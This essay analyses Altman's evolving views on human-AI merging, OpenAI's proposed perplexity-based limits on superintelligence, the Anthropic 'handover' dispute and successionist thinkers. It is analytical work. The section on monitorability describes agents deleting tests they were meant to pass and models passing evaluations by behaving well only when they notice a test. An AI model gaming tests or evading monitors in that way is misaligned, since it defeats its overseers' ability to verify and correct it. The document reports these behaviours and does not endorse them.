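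OpenAI expected daily life to remain "surprisingly constant" and AI to make only "very small discoveries" in 2026. This forecast was much too cautious. In November 2026 an Anthropic system proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, described mathematicians in disarray and a wave of hacks that used, or probably used, AI. Some of the urgency in Altman's 2026 statements may simply reflect such events.

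### In 2026, Altman talks mostly about control

In 2026, Altman at first stressed the danger that too few people would hold power. In April, he described two possible futures in *Our principles*, one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". He wanted democratic processes, rather than the labs, to settle the key decisions about AI. He also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

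Altman sounded more like his younger self that year when he told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker that winning meant people "crazy uplevel". Ten years earlier, while discussing brain uploading, he had told the same magazine that he wanted to "level up humans". The new remark could mean something less drastic, such as people learning more with an excellent AI tutor.

On 1 May Altman posted that OpenAI wanted to build tools that augment people rather than replace them. In June he and Pachocki made the same point in a note, which TechRadar quoted in its headline *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. Altman and Pachocki thought the future would be safer with power spread widely, because more of the world could then help build defences against AI's risks. Neither statement favours brain implants over other tools that augment people, such as spreadsheets.

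In August, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he feared that a handful of companies or people would control AI and that everyone else would lose their say. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported that people took his remarks as a reference to Amodei. The concern applies at least as well to Altman, who runs one of those companies.

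Altman and Amodei briefly agreed in September, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". He also supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. He then told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train an AI system unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control.

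This was stricter than OpenAI's standard from ten months earlier, which concerned deploying superintelligent systems. A developer could have met the earlier standard by building a dangerous system and keeping it in the laboratory. The new standard would apply before the system existed, which makes sense if a system might escape or do damage during training and testing. But it is also much harder to meet, because developers would have to make the case for a system they could not yet examine.

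In early November, Altman posted on X that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". On 18 November he told the New York Times that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", and that people in Silicon Valley were increasingly considering it or arguing for it. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reported that he and Brockman agreed on this but differed over the size of the risks and how to respond to them.

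Altman told the newspaper that control might pass to AI by accident as well as by design. An accidental handover sounds a lot like the merge he described in 2017, in which phones had gradually come to direct what people do. If he now thinks losing control by accident is terrible, he should think the same of some kinds of behavioural merge, but he does not seem to have said so.

### The dispute with Anthropic

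This became a public quarrel on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to unnamed people familiar with the discussions, they reasoned that once AI could demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over authority would be irrational or even unethical. They compared this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if the cars are safer than human drivers.

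Mills placed Altman among the opponents of this view, along with Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, who had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. The critics had not named Anthropic, but in his early November post Altman had objected to a future in which people are reduced to doing whatever AI systems consider worth rewarding. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". The resemblance seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

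Mills also quoted Amodei as saying that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that AI systems might one day lead scientific research and give orders to humans. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often publicly argued for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposed letting AI govern, but thought that letting it do a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, would often save lives. He also thought it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI on its own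 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his previous remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit.

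The published quotations seem to offer rather weak support for the case against Amodei. Most of them are about jobs that AI might do, and he presented the one about distributing resources as a possibility. He also suggested that AI could derive the distribution from human values. But his distinction between doing a job and governing will become harder to apply as the jobs get bigger. An AI that assigns hospital beds is doing a job, while one that divides up a country's health budget is more or less governing, and there is no obvious place to draw the line between them.

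Amodei also accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). AI companies had reasons to stress human control. Mills reported that some AI leaders feared a growing political backlash and thought talk of a handover was making it worse. Maryland's governor, a possible presidential candidate, had just argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, not robots. An AI company that benefits from saying something popular may also believe it.

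None of this settles what Altman thinks about merging, because he could oppose a handover and still want a merge. In 2017, he presented the merge as a way to keep humans from being left behind. But when Mills went through the executives' views, she associated connecting brains to computers with Elon Musk and described Altman only as a defender of human agency. If Altman still considers a merge the best case, he was no longer known for that view by then.

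### What did OpenAI propose on 30 November?

Five days after the Axios report, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and that this was a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also wrote that AI can be seen as a commercial competition, as a contest between countries, or as a matter for humanity as a whole.

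However, they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They wanted every leading lab to make the same commitment. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they argued that cautious labs would fall behind without shared rules, and cited OpenAI's September pause in training and testing its most capable models, which they said had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

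*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes the proposal's two principles. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive threshold. In practice, the labs might agree on a level of capability that no model may exceed for now. A lab that reached this level would have to stop training better models until it showed that its safeguards were good enough for the next level. It would have to do the same at each later threshold.

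Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A common way to monitor a model today is to read its chain of thought, the notes it writes while working on a problem. If an agent is about to delete the tests it was supposed to pass, it may say so in its notes, and a second program reading them can raise an alarm. This works only as long as the notes accurately reflect the model's reasoning and people or programs can understand them.

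Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had explained why this might not last. He expected the main methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improved, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Such models could pass tests by behaving well only when they notice them. Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits until they reached some concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

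Monitorability seems a sensible place to start, because developers cannot verify most other safeguards if they do not know what a model is doing. But monitoring does not keep a system under control unless somebody is able and willing to stop it when the monitor raises an alarm.

### How would perplexity measure a limit?

OpenAI wants to measure AI progress using *perplexity*, a score of how badly a model predicts text, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every point they give each possible next token a probability. A good model gives a high probability to the token that comes next.

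Suppose a model reads three tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/64. The cube root of that, because there are three tokens, is 1/4, and perplexity is one divided by this number, so it is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If a better model gives each correct token a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. Lower is better, and a model that predicted everything with certainty would score 1. In general, for *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

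perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) )

Researchers often leave out the exponential and report the *log-perplexity*, also called cross-entropy loss. For the two models above it is about 1.39 and 0.69. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" once models reached a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he did not know what these would be. If he was using natural logarithms, as is usual, this is a perplexity of almost exactly 2. Even a small drop, say from 2.1 to 2, could be transformative because models already predict the easy tokens well, so the remaining improvements have to come from hard ones, such as those in the last line of a mathematical proof, which are much easier to predict if the model can do the proof.

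Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, perplexity measures how much intelligence there is to harness, and developers do not need to guess in advance which abilities to test for. He published OpenAI's scores even though this gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase thanked the company for this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) and considered perplexity a good candidate for one such measure.

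Basing a limit on perplexity has several problems, some much easier to fix than others. Davidmanheim pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the word "lighthouse" a probability of 1/16. If the first model treats it as a single token, its perplexity on the word is 16. If the second splits it into "light" and "house" and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. The predictions are equally good, but the second model looks much more advanced. Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so comparing perplexity per token would make its models seem closer to the limit than they are. Labs could avoid this by measuring per character instead and testing all the models on the same text.

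*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) raises the more basic difficulty that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, on ten questions with two possible answers each, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 51% every time gets all ten right, but its perplexity is 1.96. A model that gives the right answer 99% on nine questions and 20% on the tenth gets one wrong, but its perplexity is only about 1.19. This is a good reason not to choose between two similar models on perplexity alone. It matters less for a limit on AI development, where the differences between generations of models are larger and the text is much more varied.

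I worry more about what happens after a model has learnt to predict text. Developers can make the same model far more capable by training it further on difficult tasks, giving it longer to think, or running many copies together. A lab that had reached the limit on perplexity could therefore keep making its products more powerful without improving their perplexity. Pachocki seems to have foreseen something like this, since he wanted the limits to depend on perplexity "and other measurements", but the limits would then have to rely heavily on those other measurements.

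Perplexity also does not measure AI relative to people, as the proposed limits require. If we compare their perplexities directly, AI passed humans long ago. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even rather small language models at predicting the next token in ordinary text, yet nobody thought those models were superintelligent. Somebody would therefore have to decide which perplexity corresponds to being, for instance, twice as smart as a person, and there is no agreed way to do this. Brock (2026) argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that there cannot be one, because nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. This may go too far, but the proposal does need a way to measure amounts of intelligence, and perplexity alone does not provide one.

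### What is missing?

Constantin reported that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, and what would happen to a lab that did not. Altman and Brockman left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

This is vaguer than *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman signed in 2023 and which proposed an international authority with the power to inspect and audit. The 2015 blog post also proposed that regulators examine companies' systems and that safeguards be mandatory beyond a checkpoint. Compared with that post, the new proposal is weaker on enforcement, and its main new idea is to tie the checkpoints to how far AI is ahead of people.

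Enforcement matters because a shared limit gives each lab a reason to cheat. If all the others stop at the threshold, a lab that secretly continues will have the best model. Perplexity is fairly easy to check, since an inspector could run a lab's models on text that wasn't in their training data. But the inspector would have to know that the lab had shown him its best model. Some labs would also never sign the agreement, and the proposal gives no way of dealing with them.

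Downes dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since its stated purpose is to start a discussion among labs that will have to agree on the numbers, but it does describe the position on 30 November, when OpenAI had not committed to stop at any particular point. Landymore mocked Altman for worrying about AI's progress as if he had no influence over it. OpenAI could have announced a provisional limit for its own models that applied as long as its competitors accepted the same one. It would have given up little if they refused, and it would have answered Amodei's charge about slogans better than two principles did.

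### Limits that rise as people do

In a summary on X, which Landymore quotes, Altman wrote that the limits could rise as people became more confident in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow". The condition about safety measures is clear, but "human capabilities" can mean quite different things, and how strict the limits are depends a good deal on which he meant.

If human capabilities include what people can do with AI tools, the limit may hardly restrict anything. For example, if AI may be at most twice as capable as people, and people start at 100, labs may build AI of up to 200. If using that AI lets people do twice as much, they count as 200 and the limit rises to 400. Each new AI raises the limit for the next one, although a requirement to show safeguards would still apply at every threshold.

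If he meant only what people can do unaided, the clause would almost never raise the limit, because education and health improve slowly and people's brains barely change. It would matter only if technology changed people themselves, through drugs, genetic engineering or brain-computer interfaces. On this reading, the proposal resembles the old argument for a merge: humans and AI should stay close enough together that neither can dominate the other, and if people want much smarter AI, they must first become much smarter.

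That is an inference, and Altman has not made it in public. Neither of the two principles mentions merging, implants or enhancement. Brockman also signed the proposal, and there is no sign that he shares Altman's old enthusiasm. The clause could mean only that people will get better at supervising AI as they gain experience. Some evidence does support the inference. Altman had written about brain interfaces only the year before, OpenAI had since invested in Merge Labs, which is trying to build them, and he had said that winning means people "crazy uplevel". The clause is compatible with a merge, and Altman probably noticed this, but one cannot conclude that he put it there for that purpose.

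This merge would in any case differ from the one in 2017, when Altman thought that nobody could stop AI and that people had to join it or be left behind. Under the 2026 proposal, AI development would have to wait for people. This answers Bostrom's objection that useful implants would arrive too late, provided the limits last until the implants are ready.

### Did Altman change his mind?

Several of Altman's views have hardly changed. In 2015 he thought that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, that developers should have to meet extra requirements as their systems became more capable, and that things might go wonderfully if developers were careful. He still appeared to think all three in November 2026. He has also consistently wanted to make people more capable, though he has at different times described this as uploading, implants, personal AI teams and tools.

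The danger Altman talked about most was extinction in 2015, conflict between two species in 2017, a shortage of computing power in 2024, and concentrated power and loss of control in 2026. A person could worry about all four, but the danger he emphasised often suited OpenAI's position at the time. In 2024 the company needed data centres, and in 2026 it had a rival that was ahead in some respects and that people suspected of wanting to hand the world over to machines.

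The audience also explains part of the pattern. Altman mentioned merging on his own blog in 2015, 2017 and 2025, and talked about levelling people up in interviews. He left merging out of *Governance of superintelligence* and *Our principles*, which appeared on OpenAI's site for customers, governments and investors. *The Intelligence Age* is an exception, since it left merging out but appeared on his own site. A chief executive might leave brain implants out of a policy document while still believing in them just as firmly. The omission from the official documents is therefore poor evidence that he gave the idea up, particularly as *The Gentle Singularity* came after the first of them.

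He does seem to have changed his mind, though, about whether the development of superhuman AI can be stopped. In 2017 he thought that nobody could stop it, and in 2023 he still thought that stopping it would be very hard. In 2026 he wrote that he would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and proposed that labs stop at agreed thresholds. Shared limits are pointless unless they can delay AI development for a while, so he must think there is at least some chance that they can. His stated preference alone would not show a change of mind, since he could still expect someone to build superintelligence and be describing only what OpenAI would do.

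This matters for the merge because the 2017 argument for it relied heavily on the claim that AI was unstoppable. If labs can limit how far AI gets ahead of people, humanity has an option besides merging and fading away, and a merge becomes one of several possible good outcomes. *The Gentle Singularity* had already treated it that way. I suspect Altman still likes the idea of a merge and expects some people to choose one, but no longer thinks humanity's survival depends on it. I am not very confident, since he has never publicly withdrawn the claim that a merge is probably the best case, and no interviewer seems to have asked him directly whether he still believes it.

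## How does wanting a merge differ from wanting AI to replace humanity?

In *The Merge*, Altman worried that humanity might be only a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. Musk had used the same image three years earlier. According to Arena's *The Silicon Man*, he tweeted in 2014 that he hoped people were not just a bootloader for digital superintelligence, but that this was "increasingly probable". By October 2026 he seemed to have accepted the idea. In a post that Torres (2026) reproduces in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A successionist could agree with that post, whereas in Altman's essay humanity has failed if it serves only as the bootloader.

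The best way to distinguish wanting a merge from successionism is to ask whether it would be a loss if AI took over and no human joined it. It also helps to ask whether the people alive now survive, whether human values continue, and whether people consent, since any one of these can happen without the others. If humanity died out peacefully and left behind machines that kept their promises and loved Schubert, some human values would continue without any humans. If a kindly AI kept everyone alive but made all the decisions, people would survive but would have consented to little of what happened to them.

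### What do avowed successionists want?

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is probably the most eminent of them. He won the Turing Award, the highest in his field, in 2025. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
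3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

This is close to what Altman thought in 2017 and has a similar weakness. Countries can restrict a technology without agreeing on how to run the world. They phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer while disagreeing about much else. AI is far more valuable than those chemicals, so restricting it would be much harder, but Sutton's argument does not show that it is impossible. The last step of his argument is also doubtful for modest differences in intelligence, since the cleverest people do not generally run countries. It is more plausible if the gap is as wide as the one between people and other animals.

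Sutton expects power to pass to AI "or augmented humans", and Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022) reports him urging people to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings with more of it. A merge would therefore count as succession for Sutton, and he and Altman could both welcome it. They would disagree about AI taking over by itself.

Sutton encourages people to feel positive about that outcome too. In his account, dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Parents can make a child without understanding how a mind works, but the designers of an artificial mind would understand it and could change it. He thinks people can choose to regard such minds as offspring or as strangers. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) called for people to embrace AI with "courage, pride,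 and a sense of adventure".

Patel replied that kinship settles very little, since the Nazis were human and people would still worry about handing power to a generation of them. When Sutton said he was open to change because the present situation is "pretty bad", Patel pointed out that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was being proposed. These are good objections, and Sutton did not really answer them. He doubted that there are universal values to teach AI, but said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

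That condition fits badly with what Sutton told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. When asked if he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he replied that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But extermination would not be voluntary, and people who object to it are not usually thinking of their DNA.

Sutton also has a moral objection to controlling AI. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at a 2023 conference that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that some of them (though not self-driving cars) might be more like citizens. Altman had also likened control to slavery, but he wanted to merge with AI rather than set it free, as Sutton would.

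Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, is more particular about what should replace humanity. He thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. An AI that killed everyone and then calculated the digits of pi forever would not qualify. His idea was the basis for "Worthy Successor", a symposium covered in a WIRED report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted in part. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a long series of interviews about which posthuman minds would deserve to take over.

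Faggella's definition includes a kind of hypothetical consent, since the successor must be one that you would prefer, but someone who did not prefer it, however wise it was, would have no veto. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* accuses successionists of contradicting themselves, because they treat humans as expendable while assuming that intelligent, conscious beings matter. This criticism is less damaging than it sounds, because Faggella could say that humans matter and that his successor would matter more. He would find it harder to explain why beings who matter should not get a say in whether anything replaces them.

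### Who wants people to stay in charge?

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reported that the former congressman Brad Carson, at an invitation-only symposium on the same idea, insisted there is an option "where AI is just a tool for us". Faggella had told WIRED that his own event was not about AI that "eternally serves as a tool". In Carson's view, AI may become extremely capable but still works for people, who need not change at all.

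Many transhumanists also want people to stay in charge, but would like them to become much more capable. One example is Dean Ball, who now works for Altman as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 post on his blog Hyperdimensional, he cheered on developers of devices that read brain signals because he thought humans might lose their primacy without a closer connection to AI.

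In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Ball attacked a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. He rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy" and hoped that people could become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). It is unclear whether an expanded man would wear a device on his head or just use a very good AI assistant. Ball also admitted that he could be wrong, and that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on its site, but Ball (2026) noted in *The Silent Consensus* that the views were his and not necessarily the company's.

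### Resignation to a benevolent AI

Some people in the AI labs expect to be ruled by an AI, even though they want neither a merge nor the end of humanity. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes talking to a man who was building AI at one of the big labs. He told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other option after superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". He still thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo was struck by how casually he said this.

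A more optimistic version of this attitude is "handoverism", the view that humanity should survive but entrust its future to AI. Teslo distinguishes it from successionism, which she thinks is uncommon. Her example is the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued that if people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they might as well ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, and she doesn't see at what point most of humanity would consent. According to Williams, Teslo estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with a higher share inside the companies. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, so her estimate is best treated as an impression.

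Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies know a handover is deeply unpopular but have no better plan. The only alternative he considers no worse than a handover is not building superintelligence. He also quotes Teslo as saying that some of the people building it want an outside force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop on their own.

Teslo's lab worker believes, as Altman did in 2017, that nobody can stop superhuman AI. Altman drew a more hopeful conclusion, because a merge would at least give people a part in what came next. By November 2026 he had a separate reason to reject a handover. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Alexander,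 by contrast, would give up control once he was sure the AI was aligned.

Few of these people have answered all four questions directly, so some of the entries in this table are inferences.

| Position | Do present people survive? | Do human values continue? | Do people consent? | Is replacement without a merge a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman in 2017 | Yes, perhaps in a changed form | Yes, at least care for one another | He does not discuss it | Yes |
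| Sutton | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | They should | Not necessarily |
| Faggella | Not necessarily | Only if they are worth keeping | Only hypothetically | No, if the successor is worthy |
| Enhancement without AI rule (Ball) | Yes | Yes | Yes, each person decides | Yes |
| AI as a tool (Carson) | Yes, unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Handover to a benevolent AI | Yes | Yes, if the AI is aligned | Probably not | Yes |

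### Is Altman a "pro-extinctionist"?

The philosopher Émile Torres, who studies the idea of human extinction, would dispute the entries for Altman. In 2026 articles for Truthdig and The Nation, Torres argued that Altman's best case is the end of humanity. The Truthdig article calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist", meaning someone who thinks humanity should go extinct and be replaced by some kind of posthuman. Torres reasons that Altman wants humans and superintelligence to form one team, and that humans would have to become digital to do this because a superintelligence cannot become a biological human. Digital people would be a new species, so in Torres's view a successful merge would end ours as surely as a superintelligence that killed everybody.

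In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) later conceded that Altman "doesn't appear to be an AI successionist". Successionists would let AI displace humanity like an invasive species on an island, while people like Altman want to become the new species themselves. Torres considers both views pro-extinctionist.

The weak step in Truthdig's argument is the claim that humans would have to become digital. Altman also named electrodes in the brain as a form of merge, and a person with electrodes in her brain is still a biological creature. Truthdig does not discuss the electrodes. Altman also called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, which implies that there are less extreme versions.

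Torres also credits Altman with predictions he did not make. According to Truthdig, Altman thinks that AI and merged people will enslave anyone who refuses to merge, and that those who refuse will then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch". But when Altman spoke of slavery in 2016, he was describing a future without any merge. He used the image of the tree branch for what would happen to humanity if it never merged, which he wanted to avoid.

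Truthdig also takes Altman's hope that people will "crazy uplevel" to mean that everyone will become a disembodied digital mind, but he didn't say that. In the same sentence, he hoped that the sci-fi future would come true "for all of us". This is some evidence against Torres's claim that Altman's utopia leaves out 99% of humanity, although Altman could hope for that future without providing it.

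The word "extinction" can also cover very different outcomes. Suppose everyone took a gene therapy that protected their descendants from cancer but left them unable to have children with untreated people. A biologist might decide that *Homo sapiens* had come to an end, but the therapy would have killed nobody, and family life would go on as before. People dread extinction mainly because they expect everyone to die and everything they care about to disappear, and a new species need not involve either.

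Torres has a much stronger case without the biology. In The Nation, Torres describes uploaded minds that have no bodies, never age, and share memories and personality traits until the boundaries between individuals dissolve. Such beings might have no families or private thoughts. Even if uploading preserved personal identity, which philosophers dispute, very little that people now recognise as human might be left. A successionist and a transhumanist could be talking about the same machines, even if the first said they deserved to inherit the universe and the second said they were still us.

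Torres makes another strong point about the people who stay as they are. Posthumans would have little use for them and might want the resources they consume, so Torres thinks it "totally implausible" that both could coexist for long. Altman would have trouble disagreeing, because he argued in 2017 that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. If merged people are very different from everyone else, a partial merge still leaves two species, with unmerged people in the weaker one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* notes that forecasts like Altman's tend to assume that the merge will be universal. His argument needs that assumption, because there would be one team only if nearly everyone merged.

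### Is gradual change an answer?

Altman could reply that the merge will be slow and that people will choose it. If each year's changes are small, humanity does not end on any particular day. In *The Gentle Romance*, a short story from Asimov Press, an AI promises a doubtful man that his posthuman self "will still be recognizable" to his current self. He replies that it may be recognizable, but not in the ways anybody wants today.

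A merge with AI that happened in small steps could spare people a shock without limiting how much humanity eventually changed. Every generation of fish closely resembled its parents, yet about 400 million years later some of their descendants are human. No generation had cause for alarm, but it would be odd to say that everything a fish cared about had survived.

Gradual change does give people a chance to stop. Someone who liked her memory implant but did not want to share her memories could keep the implant and go no further. This is an advantage over being uploaded in a single afternoon. However, Altman observed in 2017 that gradual processes are "hard to notice", and he was already struggling to resist his phone. The strength of the reply from gradual change therefore depends on how well people can refuse the next step.

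### Could people refuse?

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expected some people to plug in and many others not to. Ball had argued in 2024 that merging should be each person's decision, and hoped people could opt out for medical, family or religious reasons. But opting out was also his greatest worry, because he thought "those who merge are likely to outcompete those who do not". He concluded that governments would probably have to protect people who opted out.

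Suppose an accountant files 10 tax returns a week at $200 each, earning $2,000. Her competitors get brain implants that let them file 100 a week, and they undercut one another until the fee falls to $20. They still earn $2,000 a week, so they had brain surgery only to keep the income they already had. She now earns $200. Nobody forced her to get an implant, but refusing one cost her 90% of her income.

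She might be better off than this suggests. The same competition would make most of what she buys cheaper, and in a rich enough world $200 a week might pay for a comfortable life. It would help less with things that people have to outbid each other for, such as land or political influence.

If AI could do the returns by itself for a dollar each, an implant would not save anyone's job, and she would lose nothing by refusing it. But then merging would not keep people level with AI, and the hope that it would was much of its appeal. A merge useful enough to do what Altman wanted would therefore put heavy pressure on anyone who refused it.

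Some groups have refused powerful technologies and done well. The Amish in North America mostly do without cars and mains electricity, and their numbers have grown quickly. But they live under a government that protects their property, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court let their children leave school after the eighth grade. A community of unmerged people would similarly depend on the goodwill of its neighbours, who would be far cleverer.

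That goodwill is possible, so Torres's "totally implausible" goes too far. Societies look after many people who do no work, including the very old. They do it partly from affection, partly because old people vote, and partly because everyone expects to be old one day. Merged people might love their unmerged parents, but they would not expect to become unmerged themselves, and after a century or two few of them would know anyone unmerged. Coexistence would then depend on merged people's values. OpenAI's November proposal would not help, because it limits how far AI may surpass people but not how far some people may surpass others.

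Some people might want to merge but be unable to pay. Torres is sure that the billionaires would keep everyone else out, but also cites a figure of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT, which suggests that AI companies would rather sell to the general public. But brain surgery is harder to offer for a few dollars a month, so early implants might well go mainly to the rich. Torres makes a stronger point in asking who would own the computers that digital minds run on, since even an uploaded person who had paid for her place would depend on a company that could alter or delete her.

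Even a cheap and optional merge would change the world for people who declined it, and nobody has asked them whether they want that. Altman evidently understands the complaint. Torres quotes him saying that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why these people "get to decide what happens to me".

### Where does Altman fall?

In 2017 Altman was a transhumanist with an unusual motive, the fear of what AI would do to people who did not merge with it. He neglected consent, and Torres's stronger objections apply to the uploading he said he would love. But he was not a successionist, because he thought it would be a loss if AI simply took humanity's place. By November 2026 his public position, close to Ball's, was that he wanted people to become more capable and to remain in control of AI.

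Two of his older remarks point towards successionism. In 2015, one of the futures he hoped for had machines that were in some way humanity's descendants. In 2016, he worried that those who came after us might extinguish consciousness in the universe. If machines can be our descendants, and what matters most is that consciousness continues, then a galaxy full of conscious machines would be a success even if no human had ever joined them. Altman did not draw this conclusion, which would put him with Sutton, and the 2017 essay contradicts it. To count as a successionist, he would have to say that it would be fine for humanity to fade away without a merge, and he does not seem to have said so anywhere.

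## Do OpenAI's investments and products pursue a merge?

On 15 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was investing in Merge Labs, a start-up co-founded by Altman that aims to connect people's brains to AI without inserting electrodes into them. The investment is the clearest case of OpenAI spending money on a physical merge, and so the most promising evidence that Altman's old belief affects what the company does. The evidence for a behavioural merge is ChatGPT. Some users became so attached to one of its models that they protested when OpenAI withdrew it.

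### Who founded Merge Labs, and who paid for it?

Altman is one of the six founders of Merge Labs. Mikhail Shapiro is a professor at Caltech who engineers proteins that show up on ultrasound scans. Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman co-founded Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that builds ultrasound devices for the brain. Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig work at Tools for Humanity, another company that Altman backs, which scans people's eyes to prove that they are human.

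Merge Labs grew out of Blania's conversations with Altman and others about AGI, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Blania, Altman and Herbig questioned many brain scientists and decided that no existing approach would achieve what they wanted. Altman had been telling Core Memory's reporter for years that he was looking for a brain interface that sits outside the head, and in September 2024 the reporter put him in touch with Norman. Altman had also put his own money into Musk's Neuralink before OpenAI invested in brain interfaces, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs*.

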